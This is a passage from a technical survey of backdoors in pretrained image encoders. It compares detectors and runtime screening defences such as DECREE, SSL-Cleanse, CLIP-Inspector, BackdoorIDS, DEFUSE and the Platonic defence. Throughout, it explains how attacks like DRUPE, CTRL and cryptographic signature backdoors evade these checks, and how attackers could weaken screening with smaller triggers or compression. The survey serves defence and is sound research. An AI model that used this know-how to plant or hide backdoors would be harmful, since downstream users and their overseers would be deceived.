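| 1 | 72.48 | 69.90 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.08 | 31.00 | 0.276 |

The attack evaded detection at α = 1, but its success rate fell by 30 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by nearly four. An attacker could presumably do somewhat better with a weight between 0.5 and 1.

Feng and colleagues concluded that evading DECREE while keeping a high success rate is difficult, but the later DRUPE attack does both. The simple adaptive attack pulls all marked pictures towards one picture's embedding while pushing them apart from each other, and these goals conflict. DRUPE probably does better because it pulls the pictures towards many embeddings instead of one.

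### Why faint and varied triggers escape

DRUPE spreads out the embeddings of images that carry its trigger, so they fall short of the 0.99 similarity that DECREE requires. DECREE's search therefore has to find a different, larger pattern.

A search that minimizes the mask may miss a trigger that is a faint pattern over the whole picture. Such a trigger changes every pixel slightly, while the search tends to change a few pixels drastically. CTRL, a data-poisoning attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, scored about 0.23 on DECREE, well above the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored.

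INACTIVE and DSBA generate a different trigger for each picture, so there may be no single pattern to recover. An attacker can also train the encoder to ignore patterns that a search might find, as Liu and Zhang did with BadVision's decoys.

### Using clusters in place of classes

In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the class-by-class search by grouping the encoder's embeddings into clusters and treating each cluster as a class.

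The user first has to decide how many clusters there are. For each candidate number, the software groups the embeddings and calculates a silhouette score for every picture:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is the picture's average distance to the other pictures in its cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A picture with a = 2 and b = 6 scores 0.67, which means it fits its own cluster well. The software plots the average score against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends most sharply. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, this picked 20 clusters, but smoothing the curve first gave 100.

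SSL-Cleanse then searches for two patterns per cluster that give pictures from other clusters embeddings like those in the chosen cluster. One pattern covers little of the picture, and the other changes the pixels only slightly. The encoder fails the inspection if one cluster needs a pattern so much smaller or fainter than the rest that its anomaly score is above 2.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, and it classified 81.3% of them correctly. It caught 450 of the backdoored encoders but missed the other quarter, and it wrongly flagged 74 of the clean ones, about one in eight.

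SSL-Cleanse was tested on two attacks, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor, that were harder to detect than those in DECREE's main test. SSL-Backdoor is a poisoning attack, and its success rate was only 32% to 48%. Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy on such attacks at about 50%, no better than guessing. However, neither attack alters a finished encoder's weights, so the results don't show how well SSL-Cleanse would detect BadEncoder, which does.

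Clusters also depend on the user's pictures. If the attacker's target is a stop sign and the user's pictures all show animals, no cluster corresponds to the target. DECREE avoids this problem because it doesn't specify which embedding the marked pictures should share. SSL-Cleanse also does better with more pictures. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 encoders rose from 71% with 5% of the training data to 80% with 10%.

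### Using class names with CLIP

Because CLIP has a text encoder, a user can also substitute a list of class names for labels. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check models that an outside company has adapted by prompt tuning. The company leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text prompts for each image. A dishonest company can hide a backdoor in that network, where a scan of the image encoder would miss it.

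For each class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint pattern δ that makes unrelated pictures look like that class:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c} l_k(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } 4/255$$

Here D is a set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and l_k is a picture's similarity to the prompt for class k. The difference is positive when the picture is more similar to the prompt for class c than to any other class's prompt. The search limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so it suits the faint patterns that Neural Cleanse tends to miss.

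The search for a pattern takes about 32 steps per class. The software then tests the pattern on other pictures and gives the class a high score if the pattern often succeeds and the search was easy. It flags the model if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, an accuracy of 94%. Only ten of the models were clean, so labelling every model as backdoored would have scored 80%. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored models and flagged one clean model. It identified the right target class in 37 cases. The errors involved aircraft types, textures and satellite images, which CLIP has trouble classifying even without an attack.

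If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag about two-thirds of clean models. It flagged only one of the ten, so the real scores must be distributed differently, but ten models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored, if the user has them.

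CLIP-Inspector still reliably detected an attack trained to respond only to its exact trigger and to ignore close copies. With this training, the attack's own success rate fell by 30% to 40% on average.

The most relevant test for someone checking an image encoder is a brief one by Jindal and colleagues, who planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder by fine-tuning the whole model. They used three blended patterns, and CLIP-Inspector distinguished clean from backdoored models in every case. This is promising, but the test did not include BadEncoder or any attack designed to keep the embeddings looking normal. The search can identify a target class only if the user has included it in the list of classes to scan. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour on one high-end processor.

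### Removing a class's own features from the search

Backdoor searches that compare classes can fail because some classes are naturally easy to reach. A classifier may respond so strongly to stripes that "zebra" looks suspicious, while a real backdoor in another class goes unnoticed. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* addresses this by excluding each class's ordinary features from the search.

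The method works with several existing detectors. The most successful combination starts with MMBD, which searches for any input that gives a class the largest possible lead over its nearest rival. The user also needs a few clean pictures of each class, usually ten. The software works out which of the classifier's internal features identify the class in those pictures, and then searches with the loss

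$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

Here g_t(z) is the classifier's score for class t on input z, and C_t measures how much z resembles the class's ordinary features. A large λ forces the search to raise the score without making z resemble those features.

Suppose a search for backdoors treats the class that can reach the highest score as the most suspicious. The zebra class can reach 5 using stripes alone. A backdoored "truck" class gets 3 from its ordinary features and 2 from the trigger. These lie in perpendicular directions, so the highest score truck can reach is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, and zebra looks more suspicious. If the search cannot use either class's ordinary features, zebra drops to 0 and truck to 2, so the backdoored class now looks more suspicious.

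On classifiers built on encoders backdoored with DRUPE, adding the new term to MMBD raised the detection rate from 4% to 60%. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class. The test was small, with five downstream models and five detector runs on each, so the rates probably correspond to 1 and 15 of 25 runs.

In the main experiments, which used other classifiers, MMBD with the new term wrongly flagged clean models in 4% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on traffic signs, compared with 14% and 24% for MMBD alone. The DRUPE classifiers also identify traffic signs, so 14% is probably the better estimate of their false alarm rate.

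This method inspects a finished classifier, so it has the same limitation as Neural Cleanse. It can check the user's classifier for a backdoor, but it may miss one in the encoder that targets a different task. This check may be enough for a user with one application in mind.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors can also find real trigger-like behaviour that has an innocent cause. Huang, Erfani and colleagues reported at ICLR 2025 that a released CLIP model contained a natural backdoor, produced by ordinary training without an attacker. Jindal and colleagues note that trigger searches sometimes find adversarial noise that works on many pictures. Zhou and colleagues' patches fooled clean encoders most of the time, which shows how common such weaknesses are.

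A detector measures only how the encoder responds to a pattern. That response could be the same whether it arose by accident or was planted deliberately, so the user needs other evidence to determine intent.

The best evidence of where a weakness came from is a comparison with an earlier version of the encoder. If the pattern works on a republished copy but not on the original release, someone introduced the weakness after that release, possibly through honest fine-tuning. If it works on both, the republisher is probably not to blame. The training data can also help, if the supplier has disclosed it. A pattern that appears in thousands of similar web images with the same caption may well have become a trigger by accident, although an attacker could have put those images online. Finding the same weakness in an encoder that someone else trained on the same data would also suggest that the data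 caused it.

The recovered pattern itself is weaker evidence. On backdoored encoders, DECREE's patterns tended to cluster near the corner where the attacker put the square, while those from clean encoders spread across the image. But a natural trigger, such as a logo, could also be compact.

The supplier's intent matters when deciding whether to trust the supplier again, but less when deciding whether to use the encoder, since anyone who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it.

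### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant some backdoors that are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from one that an honest supplier trained. The strength of the result depends on what the examiner can see.

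The attack works on any classifier if the examiner can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks each input for a valid digital signature, hidden in very small changes to the input, and alters the output if it finds one. Without the attacker's secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the clean and tampered models differ. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure.

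When the examiner also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover two kinds of model: those that use random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers it starts from. Distinguishing these numbers from genuinely random ones would require solving problems that researchers believe are hard: lattice problems for the first kind of model, and a problem called planted clique for the second.

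The second set of proofs does not cover practical image encoders, which have many layers, all adjusted during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar backdoors are possible with other popular training methods. Their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad for someone who has the weights of a CLIP encoder. However, nobody has proved that backdoors in such an encoder must be detectable.

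The first result matters more for embedding services, where customers see only outputs. Its proof concerns classifiers, but a supplier could presumably use the same signature check to decide when to return a false embedding. Customers would then be unlikely to find the backdoor, however many images they tested.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for a narrower kind of attack. If the trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with the weights and enough labelled examples of triggered inputs can reconstruct the rule. The defender needs no more examples than the attacker used, because they can repeat the attacker's training procedure.

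This is little help before deployment, when the user has no triggered examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and excludes secrets that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as a supplier who controls the encoder could do.

### An order for the checks

It is sensible to start with the checks that need the least computation and data. The first is to compare the encoder with the original release, since matching weights rule out tampering by a republisher. DECREE is next because it takes seconds and needs no labels. CLIP-Inspector is worth running if the encoder comes with a text encoder, and SSL-Cleanse is an option if it doesn't. Once the user has built a classifier, they can check that specific application with the class subspace method.

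If an alarm is raised at any stage, the user can check it by running the same scan on a trusted encoder of similar design, then applying the recovered pattern to ordinary pictures to see whether it changes the application's output. If it does, using a different encoder is safer than trying to establish who was responsible.

Passing several scans is better evidence that an encoder is clean than passing one, but the scans are not independent. All four search for a pattern or input that produces an unusual response, so the same attack may evade several of them. They would probably also miss a backdoor that is dormant until the encoder is fine-tuned, so a user who fine-tunes the encoder should scan it again afterwards. Customers of an embedding service cannot run the published versions of these scans, which need access to the weights.

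| Check | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original release | Both sets of weights | The republisher did not alter the weights | A backdoor by the original developer |
| DECREE | Weights; 50 to 1,000 unlabelled pictures | The search found no small, fixed patch that makes pictures embed alike | DRUPE; faint or varying triggers |
| SSL-Cleanse | Weights; unlabelled pictures, ideally like the training data | No cluster was unusually easy to reach | A quarter of the backdoors in its own test; targets missing from the pictures |
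| CLIP-Inspector | Weights of both encoders and any added network; 1,000 unlabelled pictures; a list of classes | The search found no faint, fixed pattern that forces a listed class | Classes not on the list; classes that CLIP barely separates |
| Class subspace method with MMBD | The finished classifier; about ten labelled pictures per class | No class in this application had an unusual response after the search excluded its ordinary features | 40% of runs on DRUPE; backdoors aimed at other tasks |

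## Screening images while the encoder is in use

Users who have an encoder's weights can scan them but may miss a backdoor, and customers of an embedding service cannot scan the weights at all. Both can still check each picture as it arrives. The attacker has to send a picture containing the trigger to use the backdoor, and the user then has both the picture and its embedding.

A triggered picture of a bird gets the embedding of a truck, so the embedding doesn't match the picture. DRUPE makes triggered embeddings look like ordinary truck embeddings, but they are still wrong for a picture of a bird. Screening also doesn't require the user to find the trigger in advance, so it could work even against a cryptographic backdoor that no amount of testing would reveal, although nobody seems to have tried this.

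### PatchGuard and provable protection

An older approach protects the classifier from patches without looking for a mismatch. *PatchGuard* (2020) makes each internal feature depend on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and then masks the suspicious ones. For some pictures, this defense makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size could change the classifier's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures with such a proof.

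Jia and colleagues tried PatchGuard on classifiers built on their backdoored CIFAR10 encoder, and certified accuracy was 0% on every task. PatchGuard lowered the attack's success rate, but on traffic signs it was still 56.34%, compared with 98.64% without the defence. They suspect that certified accuracy is a loose lower bound, so the classifiers may have been more accurate in practice.

PatchGuard does better on ordinary classifiers. *PatchCensor* (2021) lists PatchGuard's certified accuracy as 33.61% on GTSRB and 46.57% on Food101. The size of BadEncoder's square may explain part of the difference, since it covers almost a tenth of the picture and the proof has to hold for anything that such a square could contain. A proof about patches also would not cover faint triggers that spread over the whole picture.

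### DeDe: rebuilding the picture from its embedding

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) proposes training a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures. An embedding contains too little detail to rebuild a picture well, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original. The user trains it on unlabelled public pictures, which don't have to resemble the encoder's training data. Up to about 1% of them can contain the trigger.

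Suppose a triggered picture of a cat has the embedding of an airplane. The decoder receives that embedding and some patches of fur, and may draw a fur-coloured airplane or something meaningless. In either case the result differs from the original picture, and a large difference raises the alarm. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, write the reconstruction error as

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\,\big\lVert M \odot \big(x - g(x_{\text{vis}}, f(x))\big)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

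Here f is the encoder, g is the decoder, M marks the hidden pixels, and x_vis is the part of image x that the decoder receives. The average is over random choices of M.

The visible patches are also DeDe's weak point, because if they reveal enough, the decoder can rebuild the picture from them without using the false embedding. Chen and colleagues showed this on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs in their work on DEFUSE, a competing method. With a trigger of size 4, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals and DeDe's area under the ROC curve fell to 0.824. This measure is the chance that DeDe rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker who knows that a user relies on DeDe can therefore weaken it by choosing a smaller trigger.

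### BackdoorIDS: masking the picture bit by bit

BackdoorIDS needs no training or extra pictures. Huang and colleagues noticed that a backdoored encoder's attention is almost entirely on the trigger while the trigger is visible. If the user covers a picture containing the trigger piece by piece, the embedding barely changes at first. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes sharply. The embedding of a clean picture tends to change more gradually.

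The method has four steps:

1. The software divides the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and covers the 256 squares one at a time in random order. It stops at three-quarters, because even clean pictures change abruptly when little is left of them.
2. It gets an embedding for each partly covered picture.
3. It calculates the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) among the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant s to get a radius. Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP.
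4. It groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points lying within the radius of each other. More than one group raises the alarm.

If the first five embeddings of a clean picture are 0.01 apart on average, s = 5 gives a radius of 0.05. All the embeddings then form one group if each later step moves the embedding by less than 0.05. In a triggered picture, the first five might be only 0.001 apart, which gives a radius of 0.005. When the trigger fails, the embedding may move by 0.6, much too far for DBSCAN to link the embeddings before and after the move.

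Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with DeDe on test sets in which 5% of the images contained a backdoor trigger. BadCLIP, one of the attacks tested, uses an optimized patch to make CLIP classify images as bananas.

| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged by BackdoorIDS | Clean pictures flagged by BackdoorIDS | Triggered pictures flagged by DeDe | Clean pictures flagged by DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
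| BadEncoder | 95.78 | 17.38 | 89.01 | 18.50 |
| DRUPE | 82.75 | 19.18 | 69.94 | 20.94 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 70.20 | 25.26 |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.84 | 25.76 | 55.12 | 27.97 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00 | 23.78 | 7.00 | 29.68 |

DeDe did worse than guessing on BadVision, flagging clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones. BackdoorIDS missed about one in six of DRUPE's triggered pictures, but only about half of those fooled the classifier.

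The false alarms are expensive. If the system rejects every flagged picture, and each rejected clean picture counts as an error, clean accuracy in the BadEncoder test falls from 79.11% to 65.69%. The attack's success rate falls from 99.48% to 4.53%. (For DRUPE, Huang and colleagues list a remaining clean accuracy of 55.95%, but the counts in their own breakdown imply about 64%.)

A coarser grid seems better in some cases. With 8 by 8 squares, the false alarm rate on the BadCLIP vision transformer fell from 25.76% to 6.67%, while the share of triggered pictures caught fell from 95.84% to 86.4%. The coarser grid also needs only a quarter as many embeddings.

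BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds per picture on the small BadEncoder model and 0.2 seconds on CLIP, using one consumer graphics card. On LLaVA-1.5 it took 3.2 seconds, which added about a third to the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer. DeDe was faster at every size, but its times exclude decoder training.

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS against noise and compression, but not against an attacker who was trying to fool it. In one case, compression alone defeated the method: it could no longer recognise triggered pictures for the BadCLIP vision transformer when they were saved as JPEGs with a quality below 40 out of 100. An attacker who uploads files could compress them on purpose, provided the trigger survives. A more determined attacker might train the encoder so that the backdoor fades gradually as the trigger disappears, which would remove the jump.

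### DEFUSE: comparing the meaning instead of the pixels

DEFUSE rebuilds the picture as DeDe does, but only checks whether the new picture shows the same thing. Chen and colleagues started with SDXL, a public diffusion model that generates pictures from text, and retrained part of it to generate them from the suspect encoder's embeddings. A trusted encoder φ then compares the original picture x with the generated one, g(f(x)):

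$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi\big(g(f(x))\big)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi\big(g(f(x))\big)\rVert}$$

If a street scene containing the trigger has the embedding of a banana, SDXL generates a picture of a banana, and the trusted encoder gives the two pictures a low similarity score. By default, DEFUSE flags a picture whose score is below 0.1. The trusted encoder was DINOv2, a public model from Meta.

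Screening works much better when it compares the meaning of an image and its reconstruction rather than their pixels. On BadEncoder, Chen and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 with DINOv2 and 0.689 with a pixel comparison. Two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel, so a pixel comparison penalizes a good reconstruction.

This method needs much more computation than DeDe. The user has to retrain parts of a large image generator, which took one pass over photographs from 900 ImageNet classes, and then generate a new picture for every picture screened. Each generated picture took 30 steps of SDXL in the main tests, although 20 were enough for the best results.

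The score also depends on the kind of picture. It tends to be low for crowded scenes, pictures with text and pictures without a clear main object, so these probably cause more false alarms. With SDXL retrained only on ImageNet, the false-alarm rate was 17% on chest X-rays, 8% on photographs of skin lesions and 2% on one set of aerial photographs. The best threshold also varied between datasets. Users can measure the false-alarm rate on their own clean pictures, but they have no triggered pictures, so they can't measure how many attacks a threshold misses.

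Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows everything about the detector and adds noise to each picture to raise its score, changing pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. This lowered the detector's area under the ROC curve to 0.78. Adding random noise to the pictures before screening raised it to 0.90. An attacker who expected the random noise could prepare for it, but Chen and colleagues did not report testing this. The test used only 50 pictures, and the attack needs separate noise for each one.

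Another attacker put up to 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3.3% of the total, into the data used to retrain SDXL, with little effect. Chen and colleagues think SDXL had already learned too much about natural pictures to pick up the false connection from a few examples.

### How much the result depends on the test

DEFUSE's comparison with DeDe used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Recall is the share of triggered pictures that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are triggered. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision across all thresholds. The last column is calculated from recall and precision, assuming that half the test pictures were triggered.

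| Attack | Detector | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Area under precision-recall curve | Implied false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | DEFUSE | 93.4 | 84.3 | 0.89 | 17.4 |
| BadEncoder | DeDe | 69.2 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 44.2 |
| DRUPE | DEFUSE | 80.2 | 84.7 | 0.81 | 14.5 |
| DRUPE | DeDe | 38.1 | 74.1 | 0.73 | 13.3 |
| BadCLIP | DEFUSE | 92.2 | 83.2 | 0.90 | 18.6 |
| BadCLIP | DeDe | 79.7 | 51.6 | 0.52 | 74.8 |

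Chen and colleagues don't give the share of triggered pictures, but their results suggest it was about half. A detector that guesses has an area equal to that share, and the weakest detectors in their comparison scored close to 0.5.

DeDe did far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' BadEncoder test, where it caught 89% of triggered pictures with 18.5% false alarms. That test used pictures of house numbers, each 32 by 32 pixels. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger pictures here, since DeDe's own paper used 64 by 64 pixels. A decoder filling in many more pixels makes more mistakes on clean pictures too, which hides the mistakes the backdoor causes.

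When choosing a detector, it helps to look for a test on pictures like one's own. The three methods published in 2026 all beat DeDe in their developers' own tests, but none of the three papers compares its method with either of the others. BackdoorIDS and DEFUSE both catch about 95% of triggered pictures in the BadEncoder attack, with a false alarm rate of about 17%. However, one result is for tiny pictures of digits and the other is for detailed photographs, so the similar figures don't show that the methods are equally good.

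### The Platonic defence: checking with other encoders

Largely the same group that built DEFUSE also developed the Platonic defence, which does not use a generated picture. It is named after the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately learn to represent the world in similar ways. If so, their embeddings of the same picture should be compatible, and when one encoder's embedding is incompatible with the others, the picture may have activated a backdoor in that encoder.

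Embeddings from different encoders have different dimensions and arrangements, so the user cannot compare them directly. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network that takes the suspect encoder's embedding and those of K trusted encoders and turns them into comparable vectors, h_s for the suspect and h₁ to h_K for the others. The score, called the energy E, is given by

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

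where α and β are constants that the network learns. The training data is a set of clean pictures. In some examples all the embeddings come from the same picture, and in others the suspect's embedding comes from a different one. The network learns to give matching examples low energy and mismatched ones high energy, and a high energy later raises the alarm. The user needs no triggered pictures and no labels.

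Chen and colleagues prove that for an ideal energy function E*, the average gap has a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \;\geq\; I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's embeddings Z_s and the trusted encoder's embeddings Z_r, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The more information the embeddings share, the easier it is to detect a mismatch.

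This is weaker protection against a backdoor than it may seem, because the proof assumes that a mismatched embedding belongs to a random other picture. An attacker who makes one speed-limit sign look like another to the encoder creates a much smaller mismatch, and the average gap doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice it.

The defence can also correct an embedding instead of rejecting the picture. Chen and colleagues train a related network to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings, guided by those of the trusted encoders. During screening, the network moves a false embedding towards one that is consistent with the trusted embeddings.

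The defence was tested on seven attacks against DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the task. SigLIP2 and DINOv2 were the trusted encoders. Without a defence, classifiers labelled 0.60% of triggered pictures correctly, and the average attack success rate was 99.18%. After correction, they labelled 66.49% correctly, and the success rate was 3.43%. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, to 77.47%. As a detector, the defence had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.94.

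Correction works much better here than with the reconstruction methods. Chen and colleagues also tried to repair embeddings by adjusting them until DeDe's decoder rebuilt the picture well. This could stop the attack, but at most 0.20% of triggered pictures were then classified correctly. DEFUSE can replace a suspicious picture with a generated one. This cut BadCLIP's success rate from 88.9% to zero, but only 28.4% of the triggered pictures then got the right label.

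The extra computation is moderate. Every picture must also go through the trusted encoders, and the correction network then runs repeatedly, but on embeddings, which are far smaller than pictures. A ten-step correction needed 36 runs of the network. Two steps were enough against one attack, but against another they left only 11.2% of pictures correctly labelled.

Chen and colleagues tested a stronger attacker by using four trusted encoders and corrupting some of them. The ranges cover the different choices of which encoders to corrupt.

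| Corrupted trusted encoders | Triggered pictures labelled correctly (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| One | 32.4 to 59.9 | 0.0 to 25.7 |
| Two | 4.1 to 52.8 | 0.0 to 78.2 |
| Three | 0.3 to 34.3 | 3.9 to 96.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The success rate depends mostly on whether SigLIP2 is corrupted. It stayed below 4% when SigLIP2 was intact, even with the other three encoders corrupted, but rose to 25.7% when SigLIP2 alone was corrupted. The network evidently relies on SigLIP2 much more than on the others, so adding more trusted encoders gives less protection than one would expect from their number.

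### Screening with an embedding service

None of the four methods needs the suspect encoder's weights, so customers of an embedding service could use any of them. But the methods differ a lot in their practical requirements.

| Method | Embeddings needed for training | Embeddings needed for each screened picture | What the customer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | An unlabelled public collection | 1 | A decoder |
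| BackdoorIDS | None | About 190, or 48 with the coarser grid | A clustering program |
| Platonic defence | Part of ImageNet | 1 | Two trusted encoders and a network that compares embeddings |
| DEFUSE | About 900,000 pictures in the published tests | 1 | A diffusion model and a trusted encoder |

BackdoorIDS is the easiest to set up but could multiply the customer's bill by almost 200. It also shows the supplier that the customer is screening images. A dishonest supplier could recognise a series of partly covered copies of one picture and return embeddings that change smoothly. With the other three methods, the customer sends each picture once and does the screening privately.

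Those three have a different drawback. Their training ties them to one version of the encoder, so if the supplier replaces it, the customer has to collect new embeddings and train again. Regularly running fixed test images through the encoder would show when this is necessary.

### When almost every alarm is false

A detector that flags 93.4% of triggered pictures and 17.4% of clean ones looks useful when half the pictures are triggered. In a working system, triggered pictures are likely to be very rare. If π is their share, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

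$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies DEFUSE's BadEncoder figures to a million pictures.

| Share of triggered pictures | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 467,000 | 87,000 | 84.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,340 | about 172,000 | 5.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | about 174,000 | 0.05% |

If one picture in 10,000 is triggered, only about one alarm in 1,900 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but misses more attacks, and results from balanced test sets don't show how many more. Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS can bring false alarms "close to zero" with other settings while still catching more triggered pictures than its competitors. But even a 1% false-alarm rate, which could be called close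 to zero, would produce about a hundred false alarms for each real one when one picture in 10,000 is triggered.

Chen and colleagues ran a harder test of DEFUSE in which 1% of the images contained a trigger and each detector could remove at most 10% of all images. Removing images at random would catch about 10% of the triggered ones. On BadEncoder, DeDe caught 15.9% and DEFUSE caught 39.4%. DEFUSE caught more on two attacks against CLIP, 73.4% on BadCLIP and 92.6% on an attack that poisons captions.

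Adding a second stage, a classifier that learns to recognise triggered pictures with the help of 10,000 clean ones, raised DEFUSE's recall to at least 99.8% on all four attacks in this test. The classifier presumably learns what the flagged pictures have in common. That should be much harder when only one flagged picture in 1,900 contains a trigger, or when the trigger is different in every picture.

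The test may be better evidence about cleaning a dataset than about live screening. BadEncoder's success rate rose from 84.1% to 87.9% after DEFUSE removed its 10% of pictures. The rate could not have risen if the removed pictures counted as blocked, so the figures may describe models retrained on the remaining pictures.

Combining two scores to reduce false alarms didn't help DEFUSE. Chen and colleagues tried raising the alarm only when two trusted encoders both found a mismatch, and also when either did. DINOv2 alone did better than every combination on all three attacks they tested. The two encoders judged the same generated picture, so a bad reconstruction could mislead both.

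The user can reduce false alarms by screening only pictures whose label would be dangerous if wrong. Suppose that label is "stop sign" and the classifier gives it to 2% of ordinary pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, about 200 get the label without the trigger and one gets it because of the trigger. Screening only these gives about 35 false alarms for each triggered picture caught, instead of 1,900 when screening all 10,000. This works because a targeted attack makes the classifier put triggered pictures in one class, but the user has to guess which classes an attacker would choose.

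It also helps if an alarm has mild consequences. A system that rejects 17% of its pictures is probably unusable, but one that sends them to a slower backup classifier may be fine.

### Why not use the trusted encoder instead?

DEFUSE and the Platonic defence both need an encoder that the user trusts. A user who trusts DINOv2 could build the classifier on it instead, avoiding both the suspect encoder and the work of screening. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues compare the Platonic defence with other defences but not with this simpler option.

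The objection is strongest for the corrected embeddings. The embedding of a triggered picture contains little information about what the picture shows, so nearly all the information in the corrected version must come from the trusted encoders. In effect, the defence converts their representations of the picture into the suspect encoder's format.

An encoder's embedding format can be worth keeping because other parts of a system depend on it. If a company has a search index with hundreds of millions of stored embeddings, changing the encoder would mean processing every picture again. A vision-language model is trained on the output of one particular image encoder, and a zero-shot classifier needs an image encoder that matches its text encoder. In these systems, screening images may take less work than replacing the encoder, at least until the next major update.

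The suspect encoder may also be better at the task than the trusted one. A specialist encoder for satellite images might distinguish crops that DINOv2 confuses. DINOv2 can still tell a wheat field from a car park, so it could help catch an attack that makes the suspect encoder mistake one for the other, but not an attack that makes it mistake wheat for barley. A trusted encoder that could detect every substitution could do the task without the suspect encoder.

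Finally, the user may not fully trust either encoder. Even if the second encoder has a backdoor, it is useful as long as it doesn't respond to the same trigger in the same way. Two unconnected suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor, so the second encoder should process a picture normally even if it triggers the first encoder's backdoor. This may not hold if both encoders come from the same original. Two repackaged copies of CLIP from different accounts may share any backdoor in the release they were made from.

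## Whether fine-tuning or repair removes the backdoor

Many users fine-tune an encoder on their own pictures. This can erase a backdoor, leave it working, or activate one that did nothing before. The outcome depends on which weights the user trains and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Frozen encoder, LoRA or full fine-tuning

Freezing the encoder leaves the attacker's weights exactly as they were, and BadEncoder achieved its high success rates under this arrangement.

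Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the encoder along with the new classifier. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper option. It keeps a layer's original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The user trains only the matrices B and A. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a 512 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 512 matrix A have 8,192 trainable numbers in total, compared with 262,144 weights in the original layer. The attacker's weights remain in the model, but adding the product BA changes what the layer outputs.

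The table gives success rates for BadEncoder, the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, and Poison-then-Hide, a dormant backdoor from Jin and colleagues.

| What the user trains | BadEncoder | Latent backdoor | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier or last layers only | 95% or more | 100% on faces | No result |
| LoRA | No result | No result | 54.98% on house numbers |
| Every layer | 9.81% on CIFAR-10, 81.28% on pets | 0% on faces | 54.10% on house numbers, 87.05% on satellite pictures |

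The LoRA figure comes from a single run that trained 2.54% of the parameters. It almost matches the average for full fine-tuning on the same task, so LoRA gives no obvious protection against this attack.

### Why full fine-tuning weakens older backdoors

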